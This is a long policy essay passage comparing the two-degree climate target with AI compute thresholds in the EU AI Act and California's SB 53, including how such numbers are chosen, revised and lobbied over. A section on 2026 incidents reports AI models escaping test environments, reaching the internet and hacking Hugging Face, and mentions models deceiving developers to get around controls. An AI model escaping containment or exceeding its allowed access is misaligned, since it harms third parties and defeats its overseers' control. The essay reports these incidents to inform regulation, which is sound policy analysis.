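Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, also gave a practical reason for choosing temperature over concentration. Estimates of climate sensitivity differed by a factor of three, so governments that agreed on a concentration might have to renegotiate it whenever the estimates changed. With a temperature limit, they could keep the goal and adjust the emissions. Victor disagreed, arguing that a goal closer to emissions is more likely to change what governments and companies do, because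 they control emissions.

A more modest version of the critics' premise is harder to answer. It holds that a limit should at least be compatible with the evidence, and that those who choose it should admit which part was a judgement. Two degrees is compatible with the evidence. Victor himself wrote that the science was "broadly consistent" with it, and with many other goals. But governments were not candid about the judgement, and presented the limit as a scientific view that scientists had never issued. People who pay more for heating because of the limit are entitled to know that half a degree of it was a margin the German council chose.

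### A conspicuous line in the wrong place

Jaeger and Jaeger defend the two-degree target without relying on its derivation. They reject the idea that two degrees separates safety from catastrophe. One feared catastrophe is the collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. Experts put the chance of this happening during the century anywhere between 0 and 80 per cent, and computer simulations suggested that it would not happen below 2.5 degrees, which would support a limit higher than two degrees. Research on ancient sea levels would support a lower limit, because it suggested that even the greenhouse gases already in the air might eventually raise the oceans by about 25 metres.

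They argue instead that two degrees works as a focal point, like the 50 km/h limit in many European towns. Drivers are safer with one limit than with many, and 50 is easier to settle on than 47 or 53. A limit of 10 would be too slow to be useful and 100 would be too dangerous, but a town doesn't need to find the exact boundaries of the sensible range. It can pick a round number within them and learn from experience.

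Jaeger and Jaeger concede that 3 °C or 2 °F might have worked as well. Two degrees Fahrenheit is about 1.1 °C, so the same defence covers limits from about 1.1 °C to 3 °C, which would lead to very different worlds. The defence gives governments a reason to keep a number that everyone already knows, but it does not show whether they chose the right one.

Learning from experience is also harder with the climate than with traffic. A town with too many accidents can lower its speed limit next year and make its roads safer at once. Most warming lasts for centuries after emissions stop, and the Greenland ice sheet might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. Knutti and colleagues warn that climate policy is not a trial-and-error experiment. Jaeger and Jaeger would revisit the limit after several decades of serious effort, and would accept a temporary rise above it if people later removed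 carbon dioxide from the air. But lost ice and extinct species would not return when the temperature fell again.

A focal point is only worth protecting if it does some good. Knutti and colleagues judged that two degrees had helped to anchor discussion but had failed to produce the necessary emission cuts. That matches the laboratory games in which players agreed on ambitious targets and then gave about half of what they had pledged. Still, having a numerical limit let negotiators measure the gap between the cuts they had promised and those needed to stay within two degrees, and in 2012 they recorded "grave concern" about that gap.

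A single temperature scale also let every delegation argue for the limit it preferred, according to *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development can deliver on Paris*, a press release from Schellnhuber's institute, PIK. Few delegations could have done the same with ocean heat content. Rahmstorf feared that reopening the question before Paris would delay an agreement by years. Victor replied that people had said the same about the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets, which he thought had wasted nearly two decades. Avoiding delay is a good reason to keep an imprecise limit only if that limit has some practical effect.

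### Evidence that arrived later

A poorly derived number can still turn out to be right. Rahmstorf argued in 2014 that research had strengthened the case for two degrees since its adoption. In 2007 the IPCC estimated that warming above 1.9 degrees would risk the irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet, which would eventually raise sea level by seven metres. Its next report lowered the start of that risk to one degree. Later studies suggested that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet had probably already become unstable.

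These findings are good reasons not to exceed two degrees, but they are equally good reasons for a lower limit. The Greenland estimate of 1.9 degrees nearly matched the target, but it appeared eleven years after European ministers had adopted that target. When the IPCC lowered the estimate to one degree, the change strengthened the case for urgent action but weakened the case for setting the limit at two degrees. Rahmstorf acknowledged that there were good arguments for lowering the limit.

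A United Nations expert dialogue reached a similar view in 2015. It rejected the idea that warming of up to two degrees is safe, and preferred to treat two degrees as a line to defend while aiming for less. The later evidence therefore supports two degrees as an upper bound, which is how the Paris Agreement treats it in aiming to keep warming "well below" that level.

### Did the target shape the evidence?

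If researchers studied two degrees because governments had already chosen it, the large literature about two degrees supports the target less than it seems to. Pielke writes that scientists do considerable work to reinforce the number's significance. Cointe and colleagues describe a milder version, in which researchers take up politicians' proposals because working on a question that governments care about gives their work an audience and some authority.

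Some studies were clearly designed around the targets. Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues (2016), in *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal*, gave examples of impacts that differ noticeably between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming. James, Washington and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing half-a-degree difference*, reviewed methods for estimating how regional climates would respond to those two levels. Scientists would have had little reason to single out that half degree if the Paris Agreement had named 1.8 and 2.4.

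That doesn't make their results wrong, since a team that compares 1.5 degrees with two can still find no difference. But such a study can show only that two degrees is worse than 1.5, not that harm accelerates at two, because it tests no temperature above two. Testing for acceleration requires measuring harm across a range of temperatures. The work on hot days did this and found no break at two. The Greenland estimates also suggest that scientists were not distorting their findings to suit the target, since the revised figure moved away from it.

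Research on whether the limit is achievable looks more vulnerable to political demand. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (Tol, 2022) reports that reviews in 2007 and 2009 found two degrees infeasible for physical, technical, economic or political reasons. Governments still wanted to know how to meet the target, so modellers gave their simulated economies more ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. They favoured growing plants, burning them for electricity and burying the carbon. Victor wrote in 2014 that almost all the scenarios likely to hold warming to two degrees relied massively on this technology, and that no such power plant yet existed.

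The modellers may have been right to add the option, because the technology might work. But a team that keeps adding options until its model meets a target has learned what would have to be true for the target to be feasible. A minister may hear that the target is feasible without hearing those conditions.

Researchers also did less of this work than the target's fame would suggest. Victor counted 14 model runs behind the IPCC's main 2014 estimate of the cost of limiting warming to two degrees, compared with 46 for limiting greenhouse gases to 550 ppm. He attributed the difference to the difficulty of reaching the stricter goal in a model at all. European leaders had stopped citing 550 ppm in 2005, but modellers still used it as a standard benchmark. Neither Victor nor Pielke counted how many studies of climate damage the two-degree target had prompted, so the size of its overall influence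 on the evidence is unknown.

### The cost-benefit route

Economists can derive a limit without looking for a natural threshold. They estimate what each further cut in warming would cost and how much damage it would prevent, then set the limit where the next cut would cost more than it saves.

Nordhaus took this route after his early work on carbon dioxide, and in 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten his earlier contribution to the two-degree target. His 2008 model put the best outcome at about 3.5 degrees, reached around 2200. That optimum was not sharply defined, because between 3 and 4 degrees, avoiding each half degree of warming cost roughly $1 trillion and prevented roughly $1 trillion of damage. In a later version of his model, the optimum was 3.5 degrees by 2100, a century sooner.

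Tol compared the Paris limits with a world that warms by 4.8 degrees by 2100. He estimated that holding warming to two degrees would cost just under 4 per cent of world output in that year and prevent damage worth about 2.8 per cent. Holding it to 1.5 degrees would cost more than 5.5 per cent and prevent damage worth about 3.1 per cent. If the world would otherwise warm by only 3.9 degrees, the benefits would fall to 1.8 per cent for the two-degree limit and 2.2 per cent for the 1.5-degree limit.

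In Tol's central estimate, the costs of the two-degree target exceed its benefits throughout the century, so changing the discount rate alone would not reverse the result. But after 2070 the range of uncertainty includes net gains. The target can therefore pass a cost-benefit test if governments give great weight to the future and to the chance that damage will be much worse than expected.

Tol also compared what different damage studies cover and concluded that, on average, they underestimate the total by 63 per cent. Raising his 2.8 per cent by that proportion gives about 4.6 per cent, which is more than the cost of the two-degree limit. But he thought badly coordinated policies could easily double that cost. Either adjustment is larger than the gap between his two central estimates.

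Supporters and critics of the limit sometimes seem further apart on cost than they are. Rahmstorf cited an IPCC estimate that meeting two degrees would slow annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points, for instance from 2 per cent to 1.94. After 90 years, consumption would be about 5 per cent lower than without the policy, slightly more than Tol's figure of just under 4 per cent of output. Victor objected that the IPCC estimate assumes immediate cooperation by all countries and the best use of every technology, and that more realistic assumptions can triple the cost.

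In 2020 Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated Nordhaus's model in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* and reached a very different answer. They corrected how the model represents the build-up of carbon dioxide and the speed at which the planet warms in response. They used higher estimates of climate damage and revised the assumptions about other greenhouse gases, carbon removal and how fast economies can decarbonise. They also replaced Nordhaus's view of what people owe future generations with a range of expert views. The optimal path stayed within two degrees of warming under about three-quarters of those views, and within 1.5 degrees under about a third.

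The weight given to the future matters so much because most of the damage comes late. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 today, and at 1 per cent it counts as $370. Tol collected published estimates of the damage done by one tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimates averaged €12 in studies that discounted future welfare at 3 per cent a year and €110 in those that did not discount it at all.

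Damage estimates also contribute to the gap. Jaeger and Jaeger compared Nordhaus's curves with curves they drew to fit the Stern Review, a British government study that expected much greater losses from climate change. They found that discounting could not explain the whole difference, because the damage curves had different shapes and the costs of deep emissions cuts differed enormously.

| Analysis | What it implies |
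|---|---|
| Nordhaus's 2008 model | Best outcome of about 3.5 °C, around 2200 |
| Tol, 2022 | Two degrees costs more than it saves, on central estimates |
| Hänsel and colleagues, 2020 | Two degrees or less is best on about three-quarters of expert views |
| Curves fitted to the Stern Review by Jaeger and Jaeger | Best outcome of about 2 °C |
| European Commission's 2005 figures, as worked out by Jaeger and Jaeger | Best outcome of 1 °C, or even 0.5 °C |

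The Commission had quoted its figures to show that the benefits of a two-degree limit outweighed the costs. Jaeger and Jaeger read them as implying that tightening the limit from 2.5 degrees to two would save 0.5 per cent of output in 2100 and cost 0.07 per cent. On those figures, Europe should have asked for a much stricter limit.

Tol's complaint in 2007 that cost-benefit studies unanimously opposed two degrees was therefore out of date by 2020. Cost-benefit analysis is still useful, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows which ones matter. But it leads to limits from 0.5 to 3.5 degrees, depending largely on how much today's voters should sacrifice for people not yet born. That is also a value judgement, and most voters would find it harder to spot than the choice between 1.5 and two degrees. Even in an analysis that supports the target, the best carbon tax soon rises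 above $100 a tonne, according to LSE's *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, a commentary by Hänsel's team.

### Whether the defence covers compute lines

The critics' premise implies that a compute threshold needs less justification than the two-degree target, because crossing 10^26 operations triggers duties, whereas two degrees is a limit on warming. Complying with those duties costs far less than replacing the world's energy supply, so a rough number is easier to excuse. Any legislature that wants a threshold still has to judge how many harmless models it will inspect to catch a dangerous one.

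Jaeger and Jaeger's defence helps compute limits much less. Nearly 200 governments would have to agree to a new temperature limit, and some would use the occasion to weaken it, whereas California's legislature can change its 10^26 compute threshold by passing a bill. A shared threshold saves companies some repeated work, but Europe's is ten times lower than California's, and neither system has collapsed because of the difference. This convenience is a small benefit to weigh against a threshold's failure to catch dangerous models.

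Later evidence hasn't justified the number either, since better algorithms keep weakening the link between computation and ability. Some research on compute thresholds also starts from the legal numbers. Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26, for example, use those figures because they are in the laws. These forecasts help a regulator plan its workload, but they don't show that a model becomes more dangerous at either figure.

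The focal point defence would be much stronger if rival companies or countries agreed on a limit to training. Each would hold back only if it expected the others to stop at the same point, and a developer that suspected cheating would have a reason to go ahead. A conspicuous number might then be worth keeping even if a slightly different one matched the danger better. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss are closer to that situation than California's reporting rule.

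## Revision: what moves a threshold once it is adopted

A rough threshold does less harm if somebody corrects it as knowledge improves. The Rotterdam team, the Asilomar scientists and the drafters of President Biden's order all expected later revisions. Whether a threshold is corrected depends largely on who has the power to change it and who benefits from leaving it as it is.

### Changing a number, or ignoring it

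Governments tightened the climate limit when they added a 1.5-degree goal alongside the two-degree one. The NIH began loosening its rules in 1978 by moving most recombinant DNA work to lower containment levels. President Trump revoked the federal AI compute threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025.

A government can also leave a threshold in place and ignore it, which is harder to spot because nobody announces it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its 2009 emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. The binding target had little effect on Canada's emissions for several years before the government announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol.

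### Who gains from delay

A revision clause specifies who may change a threshold, when and on what grounds. If only the legislature can change it, anyone who wants to keep the present number only has to block a bill. Delay in revising a fixed compute threshold benefits developers who can build powerful models below it, but hurts smaller companies, more of which cross it each year as chip prices fall.

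Legislators can instead delegate the power to change a threshold to a regulator, which employs specialists and doesn't have to compete for time in a legislative session. A ballot measure proposed in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, does this. One of its tests of a company's size is training above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". Under this arrangement, companies that a new number would bring under the rules benefit from delay. The regulator often does too, since officials attract more blame for changing a number than for leaving it alone.

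Under indexing, the threshold follows a formula and nobody has to act. Delay favours no one as long as the formula is right. But algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than inflation. Suppose a law divided its compute line by six every year when the true rate of progress was threefold. After three years the line would be too low by a factor of

6^3 ÷ 3^3 = 216 ÷ 27 = 8

and the companies it wrongly covered would have to ask the legislature for relief.

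A threshold usually stays in place until someone changes it, but one with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters renew it. The Kyoto Protocol's first emission limits expired at the end of 2012. That December, governments agreed on a second set for 2013 to 2020, which needed 144 ratifications to take effect. The 144th came in October 2020, and the new limits took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

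### How 1.5 degrees joined two

The governments of Tuvalu, whose highest point is less than five metres above the sea, and about 40 other members of the Alliance of Small Island States never regarded two degrees as safe. From 2008 they campaigned for 1.5 degrees under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". By the Copenhagen talks in 2009, more than 100 countries, most of them poor, supported the lower figure.

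The island states failed to change the two-degree target, but they won a promise that governments would assess the Copenhagen Accord by 2015 and consider a 1.5-degree limit as part of that assessment. A year later in Cancún, governments scheduled a formal review of the two-degree goal for 2013 to 2015.

For the review of the two-degree target, delegates questioned more than 70 experts over four sessions. This expert dialogue rejected two degrees as a safe level in 2015. Its report acknowledged that the science on 1.5 degrees was less robust, but advised governments to push the limit as low as possible. Saudi Arabia then fought to keep these conclusions out of formal decisions. The island states could now quote an official document, but the review had no power to change the goal.

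The change came through bargaining in Paris, where Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries that included the European Union and the United States. The resulting agreement commits its members to holding warming well below two degrees and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5. The softer wording allowed countries that disliked 1.5 to accept it. The United States also secured a sentence in the accompanying decision under which the agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. The island states therefore got the 1.5 figure partly by accepting a weaker claim to compensation.

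Most of the evidence came afterwards. In Paris, governments asked the IPCC to report on 1.5 degrees, and in October 2018 the IPCC published a comparison with two degrees, based on more than 6,000 studies.

| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline in coral reefs | 70 to 90 per cent | More than 99 per cent |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
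| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45 per cent | About 25 per cent |
| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

The lower half of the table attached dates to what had been an aspiration, which made the 1.5-degree goal much more demanding than it had looked in Paris. At that December's conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let governments "welcome" the report.

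Governments had also planned a second review of the goal, to begin in 2020, under the clause that had brought in the 1.5-degree figure. In 2019 they agreed that the review would not alter or redefine the goal, whatever it found. This stopped anyone from using it to weaken the 1.5-degree limit, but also from using it to set a lower one.

Governments kept strengthening the 1.5-degree goal by repeating it. In Glasgow in 2021 they "resolved" to pursue it, and in Dubai in 2023 they did so again. The International Court of Justice relied on these later decisions in its July 2025 advisory opinion, which concluded that 1.5 degrees had become the "primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement. Law students in the South Pacific started the campaign for that opinion, and Vanuatu took it to the United Nations General Assembly. The opinion is not binding, but national courts can cite it.

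The main climate limit became stricter while the treaty's wording stayed the same. A formal amendment would have required consensus or, failing that, a three-quarters majority, and would have bound only the countries that accepted it.

### Keeping 1.5 while passing it

Long-term average warming is still below 1.5 degrees, but the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that it would probably pass that level within a decade. The programme expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 degrees this century if countries kept all their promises, and 2.8 degrees under the policies then in place. Only about a dozen of nearly 200 countries had met the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

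Officials have kept the 1.5-degree target but have begun to speak of "overshoot", in which the world passes 1.5 degrees and later returns to it by removing carbon dioxide from the air. At the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, governments pledged to limit the size and length of any overshoot. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not include one.

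The return journey would be expensive. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45 °C, so reversing a tenth of a degree would mean removing

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 = 222 billion tonnes

or about five years of the world's current emissions. A government that accepts an overshoot of 0.3 degrees is counting on somebody later to undo about 15 years of emissions.

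Island states and large emitters still both have reasons to keep the 1.5-degree figure. Island states can use it in court and in negotiations over money, and would gain nothing from a higher number. Large emitters can leave it in place because the Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing it. Governments therefore went into the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, with the figure they had adopted in Paris.

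### Europe's unused power

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law when technology changes, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Parliament or the member governments can block an amendment within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission's power to amend lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

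The Commission has not used it, despite the requests for an update.

Two other provisions make the delay less of a problem. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many businesses use it, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none. Officials can thus correct misclassifications one model at a time. This is slower than changing the threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it can't be sure before training whether the duties will apply.

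The act also leaves it unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It requires the threshold to keep pace with the state of the art, which would raise it, but it also lists better algorithms as a reason for amendment, and accounting for those would lower it. An official who wanted to wait for clearer instructions could cite this ambiguity.

### California takes the power away from its regulators

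California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. Its successor, SB 53, initially included a similar provision. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill still allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, to keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements".

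Legislators had removed that power by September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

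In place of the rulemaking power, legislators told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to them every year. The California Department of Technology has to consider whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models at the frontier, and the law lists what it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies
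- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify it

No item on the list covers how dangerous a model just below the threshold would be. The last three items describe the practical advantages of counting computation, so a department that follows the list closely will probably recommend keeping some compute threshold. Legislators did foresee this gap, and AGORA's text of the law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

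The list also requires the department to align its definition with any that Congress adopts, as far as the state law's purposes allow. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore enter California law through the revision clause, although the legislature would still have to vote for it.

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists due dates as late as 2039 and no filings so far. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, several weeks before the incidents that changed the debate.

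### The hack that nobody had to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's law. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

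The compute line does not seem to have kept the hack outside the law's reporting rules. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only above 50 victims or $1 billion. The closest remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

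While SB 53 was going through the legislature, its drafters deliberately narrowed certain kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every odd test result, but it also removes the warnings that a reporting system is meant to collect. Airlines report near misses to provide such warnings.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Few events besides the Hugging Face attack fit that description of conduct so closely. Constantin noted that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had already been embarrassed by disclosing its own incident, so a rule that made its competitors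 disclose similar events would do it relatively little harm.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said Governor Newsom should have signed the first one. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting review appeared two months later. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University. By then there had been dozens of escapes from test environments, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The review recommends that:

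- the state, and not the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- independent testers check models during training and development as well as at release
- companies report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down, which the state could order in an emergency
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input

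None of these is a new compute figure. Read literally, baseline standards for all AI companies would also apply below 10^26, which would make that threshold matter less. The proposed cap would be a limit rather than a trigger, and officials would need a way to measure self-improvement before they could say that a company had crossed it.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January 2027. Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. They expect California's first choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

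### Anthropic's lower line

Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, proposed that federal duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

| Rule | Compute line | Money test | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The Commission amends it, unless Parliament or member governments object |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | The legislature votes, after a yearly recommendation |
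| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |

To be covered, a developer would have to meet both the compute test and the money test. The spending option would catch well-funded start-ups that fall below California's revenue threshold. Anthropic says it based the scope on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but gives no calculation. It adds that the computation needed may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but leaves the compute figure fixed, although the meaning of the compute figure changes faster.

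Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. This is a good argument for the lower threshold, because a definition of frontier models that excludes most of a leading company's new models is no longer accurate.

Anthropic also has an interest in a federal law. It is large enough to afford compliance, its main competitors would have the same duties, and one federal law would be simpler to follow than three state laws. In its framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal standard is at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. The draft bill the company circulated that autumn disappointed many safety advocates on this point. Hashim thought the draft looked like business interests winning over safety, and warned that it might make a dangerous model even harder to stop legally.

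David Sacks criticized the same draft from the opposite side. On 17 October he asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, putting the threshold about 100 times below the leading models. EconoTimes reports his argument that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

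The point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so start-ups' costs affect his own business.

Sacks's larger claim, that the rules would soon cover most of Silicon Valley, doesn't fit the framework well. Most start-ups earn far less than $500 million from AI and spend far less than $1 billion a year on research, so they would be exempt however much computation they used. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the bill keeps both money tests, it can't cover most of Silicon Valley soon. Sacks would have a stronger case if Congress dropped those tests or counted an open model's original training run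 against every company that later fine-tuned it.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability doesn't require a compute threshold, because a court looks at what a product did. But it applies mainly after harm has occurred, and a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

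The argument over 10^25 has drawn attention away from the draft bill's threshold for catastrophic harm, which Anthropic left unchanged. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as saying that this threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Anthropic's framework also follows California in making loss of control reportable only when it kills or injures someone. On the state's reading of its own law, a federal rule with that wording would not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, even if the rule started at 10^25. Mowshowitz argued that such attacks had shifted the balance of power toward people who want lower harm thresholds, because they now have real examples to point to.

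Congress has other drafts to choose from, including a revised FRONTIER Act that Representative Trahan outlined in November. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a federal minimum that states could exceed. The revised bill also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

### Evidence, organised losers and incidents

The move to 1.5 degrees began with island states that stood to lose from the two-degree target. When they won a review of that target, hardly anyone had studied 1.5 degrees. But they had a bloc of more than 100 countries in a forum that works by consensus, and richer governments that wanted a treaty valued their agreement. The IPCC's evidence came three years after the Paris Agreement and made the new target harder to abandon.

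Biologists also had a stake in changing their rules, but they could test the danger themselves and had colleagues on the committee that set the levels. Under these conditions, the NIH made the first large relaxation of its guidelines 30 months after issuing them.

New evidence has had much less effect on the compute thresholds. Researchers have for years measured a fall in the computation needed for a given ability, but neither the EU nor California has changed its threshold. The US federal threshold ended as a result of an election, for reasons that had little to do with whether 10^26 was the right level.

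California's governor responded to the July hack in about eight weeks. The response changed the parts of the law that the hack had shown to be weak, which were the definition of a reportable incident and the state's lack of power to stop a model. A serious attack by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, from a company that had never trained a larger one, would create the same pressure to change the compute threshold.

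Until something like that happens, the pressure on the threshold is uneven. Companies that would lose money if it were lowered know this and employ lobbyists, but the people who might be harmed by a model it doesn't cover don't know who they are. Campaign groups speak for them, but can't block a bill by withholding consent, as the island states could with a treaty.

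## Causation: how much the early number mattered

Adopted thresholds are hard to change, which can make whoever first named them seem largely responsible for later policy. The strongest version of this claim is that experts who name a number early set the terms on which governments later argue and act.

An early number mattered only if it persisted in official texts, people behaved differently because of it, and policy would have taken another course if the experts had kept quiet or picked a different figure. Anyone can check persistence by reading old documents, but it is poor evidence for the other two conditions, since a number may last for decades because it stops nobody from doing anything.

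### The selection problem

Histories of influential numbers usually start with a famous number and trace it back to its origin. Suppose experts propose 100 limits and governments adopt five. A historian who traces those five will find an early proposal behind each and may conclude that early proposals work, although 95 of them failed. The historian may also misjudge why the five succeeded. If all five were round numbers, roundness may seem to be the reason, but testing that requires checking how many of the 95 failures were also round.

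The remedy is to study failed numbers as well, such as the Rotterdam team's one-degree limit and Europe's discarded 550 ppm. This helps only partly, because historians can find only the failures that were well known for a while. Three other failed numbers had better prospects than most.

### Toronto's 20 per cent

In June 1988 more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The statement of the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 20 per cent below their 1988 level by 2005, as an "initial global goal". Half of the cut would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing how the world produced it. The participants estimated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would take a cut of more than 50 per cent. Environmental groups at the conference wanted developed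 countries to halve their use of fossil fuels by 2015, according to All Our Yesterdays' *Thirty five years ago, on this day, June 28, 1988, NGOs suggested* (2023), a climate history blog post.

Oppenheimer and Petsonk trace the 20 per cent target to judgements about what was politically and economically feasible. Australia, Austria and Denmark adopted versions of it around 1990, but global fossil fuel emissions rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005 and ended up roughly two-thirds above the goal.

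The Toronto figure disappeared from negotiations, but later targets took a similar form to Toronto's percentage cut from a base year by a fixed date. The 1992 climate convention told industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the Kyoto Protocol set limits averaging about 5 per cent below 1990. Even this influence is uncertain, because the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had already required percentage cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and negotiators may have copied the form from it.

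### 350 parts per million

In 2008 the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued that the world should cut atmospheric carbon dioxide from 385 ppm to 350 at most. They relied mainly on evidence from the ancient climate, which showed that the planet was nearly free of ice until the concentration fell to 450 ppm, give or take 100. The writer Bill McKibben and a group of young activists named a campaign after the 350 target, and in October 2009 their supporters held more than 5,000 events in about 180 countries.

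With a climate sensitivity of 3 degrees per doubling, 350 ppm leads to about one degree of warming:

3 × log₂(350 ÷ 280) = 0.97 °C

Hansen's evidence for a limit of 350 ppm was at least as good as the evidence for two degrees when European ministers adopted that target, yet no climate treaty includes 350 ppm. Carbon dioxide had already reached that concentration by the summer of the Toronto conference, according to The Economist's *Why tackling global warming is a challenge without precedent*. All Our Yesterdays' *June 30, 1988* gives the concentration in 2025 as 430 ppm. A government that accepted the limit would therefore have been promising to remove carbon dioxide from the air as well as emit less. The campaign for 350 ppm survived and turned to opposing pipelines and persuading investors to sell their fossil fuel shares.

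### 10^20 operations a second

President Biden's 2023 order also made companies tell the government about their largest computing clusters, including where they were. Its threshold of 10^20 operations a second corresponded to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second each:

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000

California's 2024 bill, which was vetoed, copied both this number and the 10^26 threshold for models. It would have required the operators of such clusters to check who their customers were. The state's 2025 law kept only the threshold for models.

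The two thresholds had the same drafters, date and presidential backing, both were powers of ten, and the order explained neither, so these features cannot account for their different outcomes. The cluster rule would have burdened cloud companies and data-centre owners, while the model threshold applied to a few developers, several of which had already published safety policies. Legislators could also delete the cluster rule without rewriting anything else, but the model threshold of 10^26 was harder to delete because the law needs some definition of a frontier model.

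### The 3 per cent deficit ceiling

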